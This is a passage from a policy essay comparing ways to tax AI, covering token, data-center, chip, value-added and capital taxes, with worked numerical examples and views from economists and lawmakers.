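Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption. A household with a chatbot subscription would pay the tax, while a business that buys a chatbot from another business would not. The business exemption is meant to avoid discouraging investment in AI, but it works against their other goal of stopping tax systems from favoring automated labor over human labor. A translation agency that replaces its translator with AI buys tokens as a business, so a strict exemption would leave that purchase untaxed. H.R. 10044, by contrast, would tax AI companies on their sales to businesses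 too.

### Three stages of audit

Cloud providers would stand between the AI company and the tax authority. They often run the model on the AI company's behalf, so they can keep their own records of usage, work out the tax and report it. Irwin and colleagues describe three stages:

1. The cloud provider checks the reported number of tokens against its own logs, without access to the inside of the model.
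2. If that fails, the AI company pays a standard amount based on average usage for that type of model. Norway has used similar "norm taxes" against tax evasion.
3. If that fails too, the AI company has to show outside auditors how its model generated the text.

Counting tokens is hard because a token is not a standard unit. The same sentence may be 20 tokens in one model and 25 in another, and the number also varies by language. Many models also write out reasoning that the customer never sees. One interviewee in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* warned that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble."

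The second stage limits the damage from a wrong count but creates new errors. If similar models average 2,000 tokens per request and a company reports 500, it might have to pay tax on 2,000 per request, even if its model really gives short answers.

Irwin and colleagues say the first two stages are still unsolved problems, so for now an audit would have to use the third. They consider the third stage much harder to write into law because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

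A tax on the amount billed could avoid some of this work, because an auditor can check sales from invoices, as with an ordinary sales tax. The auditor would need a token count only when the bill doesn't reflect usage, as with a flat subscription.

### A tax on computing operations

A government could also tax the arithmetic operations that chips perform. Irwin and colleagues accept that operations may be easier to audit than tokens, but think they are a worse measure of the value of the human work that AI displaces. In their example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer then improves the model so that it produces the same tokens with half the operations. The code displaces as much human work as before and the token tax stays the same, but the tax on operations falls by half.

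That is true of a fixed charge per token, but not necessarily of the proposed percentage tax. If the code cost $1 and competition cuts the price to 60 cents, a 10% token tax falls from 10 cents to 6. A later model might also write the same website in only 500 tokens, which would reduce the fixed charge. Both taxes can therefore shrink as AI gets cheaper, even though customers gain more.

The tax on operations has the clear advantage that it could apply to a bank that runs Kimi on its own servers, because chips perform operations whether or not anyone sells the result. But the tax would also fall on developers who give their models away, unless the law exempted training. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two taxes.

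### Senator Wyden's tax on data centers

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wants to tax data centers, where most AI runs. The committee's Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a tax on the gross receipts of data-center operators in the United States, at a "low single-digit rate". The operator is generally whoever runs the data center and can sell its services, even if someone else owns the building.

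A tax on receipts misses the computing a company does in its own data center for its own AI service, because the company doesn't bill itself for it. For the largest companies, the staff would therefore set "deemed minimum" receipts, calculated from part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as wages and electricity, and a profit markup. Each company would pay tax on its actual receipts or the deemed minimum, whichever was higher.

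If the formula counts $2 billion of equipment costs and $500 million of expenses for the year, then adds a 10% markup, the deemed receipts are $2.75 billion. A 3% tax on them is $82.5 million, even if the data center has no outside customers. The staff suggest that the rule might cover, for example, operators with more than $25 billion of data-center assets, and data centers that mainly serve a customer who spends at least $2 billion a year on such services.

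The proposal exempts small in-house IT departments if the business owns them, uses them for its own workforce and doesn't sell AI or cloud services. It also exempts small local operators unless they sell to a hyperscaler (a giant cloud company). For all but the largest companies, equipment from before 2024 reduces the tax. If $1 million of a data center's $5 million in equipment dates from 2023, its operator owes 20% less.

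Wyden would also end several tax breaks for new data centers, including the immediate deduction of the full cost of equipment. The Tax Foundation warns that ending this deduction may drive AI investment overseas. The staff have not decided how to treat foreign data centers that serve American customers, though they would tax data centers in space.

Wyden released draft legislation on October 23 for a tax meant to help pay for assistance to workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). A separate draft bill from the same day would create an allowance for jobseekers, including gig workers, and "transition wages" for people who retrain after AI displaces them. A freelance translator in the United States might qualify for this help without having any claim on an AI company.

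A simpler bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would tax the electricity that data centers use. Leddy reports that those with more than 1 megawatt of capacity would pay 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and that Salinas expects this to raise $1.76 billion a year. A data center that drew 2 megawatts all year would owe about $175,000. The government could calculate the tax from a meter reading, whether or not the operator sold anything.

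### Charging for the chips

Ramzanali lists two kinds of chip tax: a tax on computer equipment, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. Data-center operators would pay some of these taxes, and importers or exporters would pay the rest. Like Germany's levy on tape recorders, a chip tax would not require anyone to find out how the buyer uses the equipment.

The United States has already tried a tax on computing power. In January 2026, President Trump ordered a 25% tariff on advanced chips of the kind AI data centers use. Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026) explains that the order targets chips bound for China if their makers don't invest in American factories. The tariff was meant to protect national security, not to share AI wealth, but it applied to the same hardware as a tax meant to share that wealth would.

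### A hospital that stops buying tokens

Suppose a hospital buys $1 million of tokens a year. The seller spends $500,000 of that at a data center, and $200,000 of the data center's share pays for chips, with their cost spread over their working life. This example compares a 10% token tax, a 3% data-center tax and a 10% chip levy. The hospital could arguably be exempt from the token tax because it buys tokens as an input to treatment, but the example treats it as a final consumer.

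The hospital then switches to Kimi K3. It could rent machines from the same data center for $500,000 a year, or buy its own. Fitting K3 in memory takes at least 20 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the hospital buys 32 to handle busy hours. At an assumed $30,000 each, they cost $960,000, or $240,000 a year if they last four years.

| Tax per year | Buys tokens | Runs K3 on rented machines | Runs K3 on its own machines |
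|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax, 10% | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Data-center tax, 3% | $15,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| Chip levy, 10% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $24,000 |

The token tax raises the most at first, but nothing once the hospital stops buying tokens. The data-center tax still applies if the hospital rents machines, but probably not if it owns them, because of the exemption for small IT departments. The chip levy raises slightly more than before, since the hospital needs spare chips that a data center could share among many customers. In practice, the hospital would pay the whole $96,000 when it bought the chips and nothing for the next three years. The levy would have to be about 42% to raise as much as the token tax did.

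The token tax could itself cause the hospital to switch from buying tokens to running its own machines. If running the machines costs $1.05 million a year in total, the hospital is better off buying tokens for $1 million. If the seller passes on the tax, the tokens cost $1.1 million, and the hospital saves $50,000 by switching. The government then collects no token tax, and the hospital spends $50,000 more on AI than it did before the tax.

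### Computing that nobody sells

Irwin and colleagues call self-hosted models a core problem for their audits, because no cloud provider is there to keep a record. They describe the problem as companies trying to avoid the tax, but a hospital may run its own model simply to keep patient records in the building. A surcharge on sales doesn't apply to that use because there is no sale, and better audits can't change that. The law would have to make the hospital's own use taxable.

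Irwin and colleagues suggest starting research with an international register of advanced chips and with hardware that could confirm how its owner is using it. A register might show that the hospital had 32 chips, but not whether it used them to read scans or to replace its billing staff. Closer monitoring would reveal more, but few hospitals would welcome it on machines that hold medical records. In October 2026, INET Oxford's announcement of Irwin's talk, *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, still described many technical, economic and legal questions about the tax as unanswered.

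Extending Wyden's deemed minimum might work better for large companies. Suppose a bank spends $100 million a year on its own AI machines, including equipment, electricity and staff. A 3% tax on those costs would be $3 million. Auditors could work from the bank's accounts without counting tokens or asking whether AI had cut any jobs. Under the August proposal, the bank would probably owe nothing. Its data center might be too large for the IT exemption, but the data center has no receipts, and the bank is far below the suggested $25 billion threshold.

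Lowering the threshold would close much of the gap, but the accounts would have to separate AI servers from those that process card payments. Wyden's tax doesn't make that distinction. Its definition of a data center covers facilities that store email or stream films, so it taxes a good deal of computing unrelated to AI.

The gap is probably small for the biggest models, which few customers are likely to run themselves. It could grow if the tax made self-hosting cheaper by comparison.

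### Whether the hardware stays concentrated

A few companies make and own most AI hardware. The case for taxing it is that this will remain true even if thousands of people develop the models. A 10% levy on Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 would have raised about $11.6 billion, if all of that revenue had come from AI chips and the levy had not reduced sales. According to Reason, 90% of advanced chips are made abroad, so the United States could collect a levy on most of them at the border.

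Ownership of data centers is also concentrated. Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee expect hyperscalers to spend roughly $700 billion on data centers in 2026. Ramzanali says Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia already make large profits from AI infrastructure and products that distribute AI.

A chip levy could apply even to decentralized training. If a levy had been in place when Nvidia sold the chips used for Covenant-72B, every participant would probably have borne some of the cost, without anyone having to identify them.

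But the collection point is less secure than these figures suggest. Google designs its own chips, and a levy on sales would miss any it keeps for itself. Huawei's chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the United States can't tax a chip that is made and used in China. Irwin and colleagues also point out that advanced chips are concentrated in a few rich countries, and that other countries rent computing from them. A tax on data centers or chips would therefore tend to raise money in those rich countries, while Irwin and colleagues' token tax would raise it where people use AI.

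Small models are a bigger problem for the claim. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. If such a model is good enough for a translation agency's routine letters, the agency can do the work without buying tokens, renting a data center or owning an AI chip, and all three taxes collect nothing.

A government could extend the levy to every laptop and phone, but most buyers would then pay for AI work they never do on their devices. The rate would have to be low, and the levy would be even less related to anyone's gains from AI.

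More efficient models could also move work off the taxed hardware. If the hardware needed for the hospital's work halved every year, one chip would be enough after five years, and the levy on a new set of chips would fall from $96,000 to $3,000. Total revenue might still grow if cheaper AI led people to use so much more of it that chip sales kept rising. William Stanley Jevons observed a similar effect in the nineteenth century, when better steam engines increased the use of coal by making its energy cheaper. But revenue would then depend on the most demanding work, as ordinary tasks moved to untaxed devices.

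### The burden on useful work

The Cato Institute (2026) argues that taxes on chips, power and data centers raise costs before anyone has produced a final good, and that these costs build up at each stage of production. If a levy adds $20,000 to a data center's costs, and the data center and then the AI company each add a 20% markup, a hospital buying the AI service pays $28,800 more, although the government receives only $20,000. Cato also cites the economist Brian Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026).

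Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, makes a related objection to taxing receipts. Michel takes a model data center with $220 million in revenue and a 15% pre-tax profit margin, or $33 million in profit. A 3% tax on revenue would cost it $6.6 million, or 20% of that profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take 80% of profit, nothing would be left. At a 10% margin, the Wyden tax alone would take 30% of profit, so operators with the lowest margins would lose the largest share of their profit.

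This assumes that the operator can't raise its prices. Demand for computing is so high that many operators could probably pass a 3% charge on to their customers. Michel would rather leave the gains from AI to existing taxes on profits and capital gains. But those taxes can also miss a lot. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, compared with the standard corporate rate of 21%.

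A usage tax also applies to work that makes nobody rich. A hospital that cut no jobs and made no extra profit would pay the same tax per token as a clinic that dismissed its radiologists. Exempting businesses would spare both but leave households to pay. A 10% tax would add $2 a month to a $20 subscription, so someone who values the service at $21 would cancel, and the government would collect nothing from them. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that higher prices could exclude people who can barely afford the service.

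How much these costs matter depends on the purpose of the tax. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that people are debating which tax to choose before settling what lawmakers want to achieve. Wyden's staff want money partly because data centers strain power and water supplies, and unprofitable data centers do this too. A charge for that strain can be justified without a windfall, but a tax meant to share a windfall requires one, and token or chip use doesn't show who has one.

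Irwin and colleagues suggest waiting until AI has transformed economic growth and then taxing only firms whose profits exceed a threshold. That would protect useful adoption in the early years. But it would bring back the weakness of the Windfall Clause, because with enough competition no firm may ever reach the threshold, however much people use AI.

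## General taxes on consumption and capital, and sharing across borders

A translation agency that runs a free model on a laptop can avoid taxes on tokens, data centers and AI chips. But it still sells translations and makes a profit, and a government can tax both the sales and the profit without knowing which model the agency used. If general taxes can collect a share of AI wealth, nobody has to identify the AI or its owner.

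In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood work out which taxes a government should rely on as AI takes over more work. In a shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), they disclose that Korinek serves unpaid on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. They say Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

### How much a tax on labor can raise

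Taxes on labor bring in about two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to Wenger's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026). Korinek and Lockwood put the figure at about three-quarters. If machines do more of the work, a larger share of the country's income will go to the owners of equipment, buildings, software and other capital, and a smaller share to workers.

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on labor income could raise, as a share of the economy's output:

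(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the capital share, the fraction of output that goes to the owners of capital. The Frisch elasticity of labor supply, ε, measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their hourly take-home pay when the value they place on an extra dollar stays the same. If ε is 0.5, a 10% cut in hourly take-home pay reduces hours by about 5%.

A higher tax rate takes more of each dollar earned, but people then work less. Revenue peaks at a rate of 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)), and multiplying that rate by labor's share of output, 1 − α, gives the formula. With ε at 0.5, an illustrative value, the results are:

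| Capital share | Tax rate that raises the most | Most revenue, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 77% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 91% | 18% |

All US taxes together raise about 25% of output. With a capital share of 0.4, labor taxes alone could in theory raise that much. With a capital share of 0.8 they couldn't, even at a rate of 91%. If the elasticity ε were 1, labor taxes could raise at most 38% of output in the first case and 17% in the second, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact elasticity.

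A smaller share of output could still be more money. If output tripled while the capital share rose from 0.4 to 0.8, 18% of the new output would be more than 46% of the old. Forecasts for the US budget are also less alarming than the formula. Gordon and Patel describe a working paper by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI reduces projected federal debt in every scenario, by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP after three decades. The reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs and the gains go to the richest people. Even in the best case, debt would still rise from 101% of GDP today to about 126%.

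### Why consumption taxes come first

In the first of Korinek and Lockwood's two stages, human work matters less and less, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. A government can tax this spending, whether the money came from wages, shares or an inheritance. A constant 25% tax on consumption has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages and on the wealth people already hold. Either way, $100 buys $80 worth of goods. Retired people might object, since many paid income tax on the money they saved and would now pay tax again when they spent it.

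A tax on income from capital also makes saving less attractive, so the economy ends up with fewer machines. Suppose an investment will double $100. Under the 25% consumption tax, its owner can buy $80 of goods now or $160 later, so waiting still doubles what they can buy. Under a 20% tax on investment income alone, they can buy $100 of goods now or $180 later, so waiting increases what they can buy by only 80%.

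Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a government can replace any tax on ordinary investment income with a higher consumption tax, adjust the labor tax, and leave nobody worse off. The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that their relative earning power never changes. Neither assumption holds for a translator whose clients have switched to AI, so the result applies less well to years when many people are losing work.

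In the second stage, AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use up a growing part of it, for instance by building data centers and power plants for their own purposes. A consumption tax would miss that spending, so the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow for later.

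In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax rate is 1 − β, where β is how much people value consumption next year relative to this year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%. AI systems that had $100 trillion left after their own spending would pay $4 trillion and reinvest the rest. Under another common assumption about how willing people are to wait, the rate is about 11%.

This second stage is hypothetical, and it brings back the problem of finding the owner. A consumption tax doesn't depend on who made the AI, but a tax on an AI system's capital requires someone to decide what the system owns. Korinek and Lockwood suggest building on the corporate income tax, which already applies to legal entities that aren't human. An autonomous network that never registered as a company could be as hard to tax as the training network under the Sanders bill.

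### One invoice and two ways to run a model

The most common general consumption tax is the value-added tax, or VAT. Each business charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid on its purchases, and sends the difference to the government.

Suppose the VAT rate is 20% and the translation agency bills a household $100 plus $20 in VAT for a document. The agency could buy the AI it needs from a host for $30, or run an open model itself and spend $10 on electricity and rented hardware. It buys nothing else.

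| | Buys tokens from a host | Runs an open model itself |
|---|---|---|
| VAT charged to the household | $20 | $20 |
| VAT subtracted for purchases | $6 | $2 |
| VAT the agency pays | $14 | $18 |
| VAT its suppliers pay | $6 | $2 |
| Total for the government | $20 | $20 |

If the agency runs the model itself, it spends $20 less on AI but also has $4 less VAT to subtract. The government collects $20 in VAT either way and doesn't need to count tokens or learn who trained the model.

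If the customer were a law firm, it would charge VAT on its own bill to a client and subtract the $20 from the VAT it owes. The tax therefore falls on final buyers and doesn't discourage businesses from using AI. Korinek and Lockwood want the same result from token taxes, so they would exempt businesses from them.

VAT works less well for banks, insurers and hospitals, because many countries exempt much of what they sell. An exempt insurer charges its customers no VAT and can't recover the VAT on its purchases. If it bought $6 million of tokens, it would pay $1.2 million in VAT. If it ran Kimi itself, it would pay VAT on servers and electricity but not on the wages of the staff who maintained them. VAT can therefore encourage such companies to self-host, just as a token tax can.

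The United States has only state and local sales taxes, so it would have to create a VAT or extend those taxes. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, counts the spread of VAT in the late twentieth century among the major innovations in public finance that followed large economic changes. Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that a consumption tax replacing every existing US tax would need a rate of about 37.5%.

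### What never appears on an invoice

A household that uses a free chatbot pays no VAT on it because there is no price to tax. Someone who runs a small open model at home pays VAT on the laptop and the electricity, but not on anything the model does.

People can also use AI to do work they used to pay for. Suppose a household paid an accountant $500 plus $100 in VAT to prepare its tax return, and now prepares it with a free model. If the household spends the $600 on other taxed goods, the government still collects $100. But the household has the tax return and $500 worth of other goods, and has paid tax only on the goods.

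VAT itself makes doing the work at home more attractive, since households avoid the tax they would pay on an accountant's fee. Korinek and Lockwood give the older example of washing dishes by hand to avoid buying a dishwasher. Their partial remedy is a higher tax on goods people use in untaxed activities. For AI at home, that could mean a higher tax on laptops, but like Germany's copying levy, it would charge many buyers for something they never do.

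The gains from lower prices also escape tax. When the price of a translation falls from $80 to $6, the VAT on it falls from $16 to $1.20. If the customer spends the savings on other taxed goods, the government collects the missing $14.80 there, but it gets no extra revenue from the customer's gain. That may not matter much, since the customer already has a share of the benefits from AI, but it leaves the government with no new money to help the translator.

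A government could still redistribute the money it collects from a value-added tax (VAT). Suppose nine people each spend $30,000 a year before tax and a tenth spends $330,000. A 20% VAT raises $120,000. If the government then pays each person $12,000, each of the nine gains $6,000 after tax and the tenth loses $54,000. This works only if rich people spend their money. A founder who owns $20 billion of shares and spends $20 million a year would pay $4 million in VAT, or 0.02% of the fortune.

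### Taxing profits wherever they end up

When a model is free, much of the profit goes to businesses that own something scarce, such as a chip maker or an insurer with ten million customers. Some of that profit is what economists call rent, a return above the minimum that would have persuaded the owner to invest. Korinek and Lockwood list land, radio spectrum, unique datasets and monopoly power as possible sources of rent. A tax on pure rent doesn't discourage investment, because the investment is still worth making after the tax.

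A cash-flow tax can separate rent from an ordinary return. It lets a business deduct the full cost of an investment at once, but not the interest on its loans. At a 25% rate, a company that buys $100 of chips saves $25 in tax, so the chips cost it $75. If they bring in $110 a year later, the company pays $27.50 and keeps $82.50, a return of 10%, the same as it would earn without the tax. If they bring in $200, the government collects $50 after giving up $25.

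This works only if the government also shares in losses, for example by paying $25 to a start-up that has no profit to deduct the chips from. Rent is also hard to distinguish from luck. If nine AI companies fail and one makes a fortune, part of that fortune may be the reward investors needed to take the risk.

Gordon and Patel would tax capital income more heavily generally, and they regard a broad consumption tax as another way to tax that income. Their options include higher rates on corporate profits and capital gains. They also mention ending "step-up in basis", which lets heirs avoid tax on gains that built up before they inherited an asset. In the scenario where workers lose their jobs to AI, taxing the resulting capital income at ordinary rates would bring federal debt below its current share of GDP.

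The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel go further, according to a New York Times article excerpted on TaxProf Blog. They argue that advanced robots and AI undermine economists' usual warning that taxing machines hurts workers, who need machines to be productive. Korinek and Lockwood agree that capital taxes eventually become more important, but they would wait until AI systems absorb much of the economy's output, unless consumption taxes reach their practical limits sooner. The two pairs disagree largely about timing, and if a government waits too long, a few people could already own most of the capital.

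Free models might make profits easier to tax. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational companies avoid tax by moving software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. The local business pays the affiliate to use them, which reduces its taxable profit. A business that uses a free model has no licence fee to deduct, though it could still give an affiliate the rights to a fine-tuned version and pay to use it.

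### Objections to taxing AI alone

Gordon and Patel argue that a special tax on AI can't both slow AI down and raise a lot of money, because discouraging people from using AI leaves less to tax. They worry about a "fiscal illusion" in which lawmakers pass a narrow AI tax and think they have solved the budget problem.

Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, argues that a compute tax would slow productivity growth, drive investment abroad, and do little for workers. The Tax Foundation also opposes taxes aimed at AI and prefers a general shift towards taxing consumption. The Cato Institute rejects three premises of many of these proposals: that labor's share of income has fallen, that AI is making this worse, and that the tax code favors capital.

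A neutral tax has drawbacks. Ramzanali points out that AI taxes can discourage layoffs, limit corporate power and make data centers pay for the burdens they put on nearby communities. VAT does none of these things. Korinek and Lockwood also accept that taxing machines that replace workers may lead developers to build tools that help workers instead. This stops working once labor has lost most of its value, so it is an argument for introducing the tax early. But a government that only wants a share of AI's gains has little reason to single out AI, because so many of those gains go to companies that don't sell AI.

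### Taxing foreign companies

VAT normally goes to the country where the customer lives. Suppose a country charges 16% and a million of its households each pay a foreign AI company $20 a month before tax. The country could require the company to register and pay $38.4 million a year in VAT, wherever the model runs. If local businesses run open models instead, the country collects VAT on their sales.

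Poorer countries would benefit less. Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI’s benefits* notes that the cost of computing makes AI unaffordable for some low-income countries and small firms. A country whose people buy little AI collects little tax on it, even if AI abroad now does work that its translators or call centers used to do.

Some countries have tried digital services taxes, which usually take a percentage of large technology companies' revenue from local users. Most of those companies are American, and the US government has threatened tariffs in response. Canada passed a 3% digital services tax. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and two days later Canada said it would repeal the tax, just before the first payments were due. Irwin and colleagues list a veto by AI superpowers among the objections to their own token tax.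 A general VAT is easier to defend because local and foreign sellers charge the same rate.

Owners may also respond to a tax on capital by moving the capital to another country. In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, Bastani, of the research institute IFAU, says a large increase in capital taxes would require global coordination, which he doesn't expect. Bogenschneider, who has written about robot taxes, disagrees, because high-tax countries already have a great deal of capital and economic activity while low-tax countries have little. But companies may accept taxes in high-tax countries because their customers are there. If so, a tax on an insurer's local profits would be harder to avoid than a tax on a data center, which a company can build elsewhere.

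### A state's budget and a promise to humanity

Taxes have one large advantage over pledges because they don't depend on a single company getting rich. In the earlier example of $6 trillion in annual AI profit, suppose every company is American, has signed the Windfall Clause and pays the full 21% federal tax on its profits.

| Who gets the $6 trillion | Windfall Clause | Corporate income tax |
|---|---|---|
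| One company | $971 billion | $1.26 trillion |
| Sixty equal companies | $0 | $1.26 trillion |
| Customers, through lower prices | $0 | $0 |

The corporate tax would raise the same amount whether the profits went to sixty companies or one, and it wouldn't depend on any of them having signed an agreement. In practice it would raise less than the 21% rate implies, since large technology companies often pay far below that rate.

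The pledge could share the money with more people than the tax would. The clause's $971 billion could go to everyone on Earth, at about $120 each. The $1.26 trillion in tax would come to about $3,700 per American, and Congress would have no duty to send any of it abroad. A translator in Brazil can't vote for Congress. Brazil can tax what its own residents earn and spend, but not the profits an American insurer makes in the United States with a free model.

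O'Keefe and colleagues see taxation partly as a reason for companies to sign the clause, suggesting that governments may be less likely to tax a signatory excessively or seize its property. They also argue that if the clause merely replaces taxes, the company improves its reputation at no extra cost. But then the company gives up no more than it would have paid in tax. If it donated $10 billion and its home country cut its taxes by $10 billion, that country's residents would be paying for the donation. This might still be fairer to the world as a whole, though the residents might reasonably want a say in the decision.

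Korinek and Lockwood treat pledges as a complement to taxes. They recommend preparing with windfall clauses and public investment funds, because both pay more if AI transforms the economy and little if it doesn't.

Governments could also share what they collect. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three approaches:

- sharing what developers need, such as computing power, data and skilled people;
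- sharing access to finished AI systems, including through open models;
- sharing money, from company profits or tax revenue, through cash transfers, shares in AI companies or a global development fund.

Open models already provide some access to AI without anyone's agreement. But people need computers and reliable internet to use them, so Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and with AI applications for development goals, which carry little risk. Sharing money would help people who can't use AI at all, but someone has to collect it first.

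Dennis and colleagues also warn that benefit sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI quickly anyway, or may fail because countries have competing interests, which could limit what they are willing to share. Sharing powerful systems could increase the danger of misuse. A rich country could also use the benefits to pressure poorer ones, for example by threatening to stop payments unless they buy its technology. An independent trust funded by a pledge would have less reason to do that.

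A law could tax widely and give some of the money away, as donors pledge to do. If Congress sent 1% of the $1.26 trillion abroad, it would give $12.6 billion a year, or about $18 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. A later Congress could repeal the law, just as Anthropic's founders can revoke their pledges.
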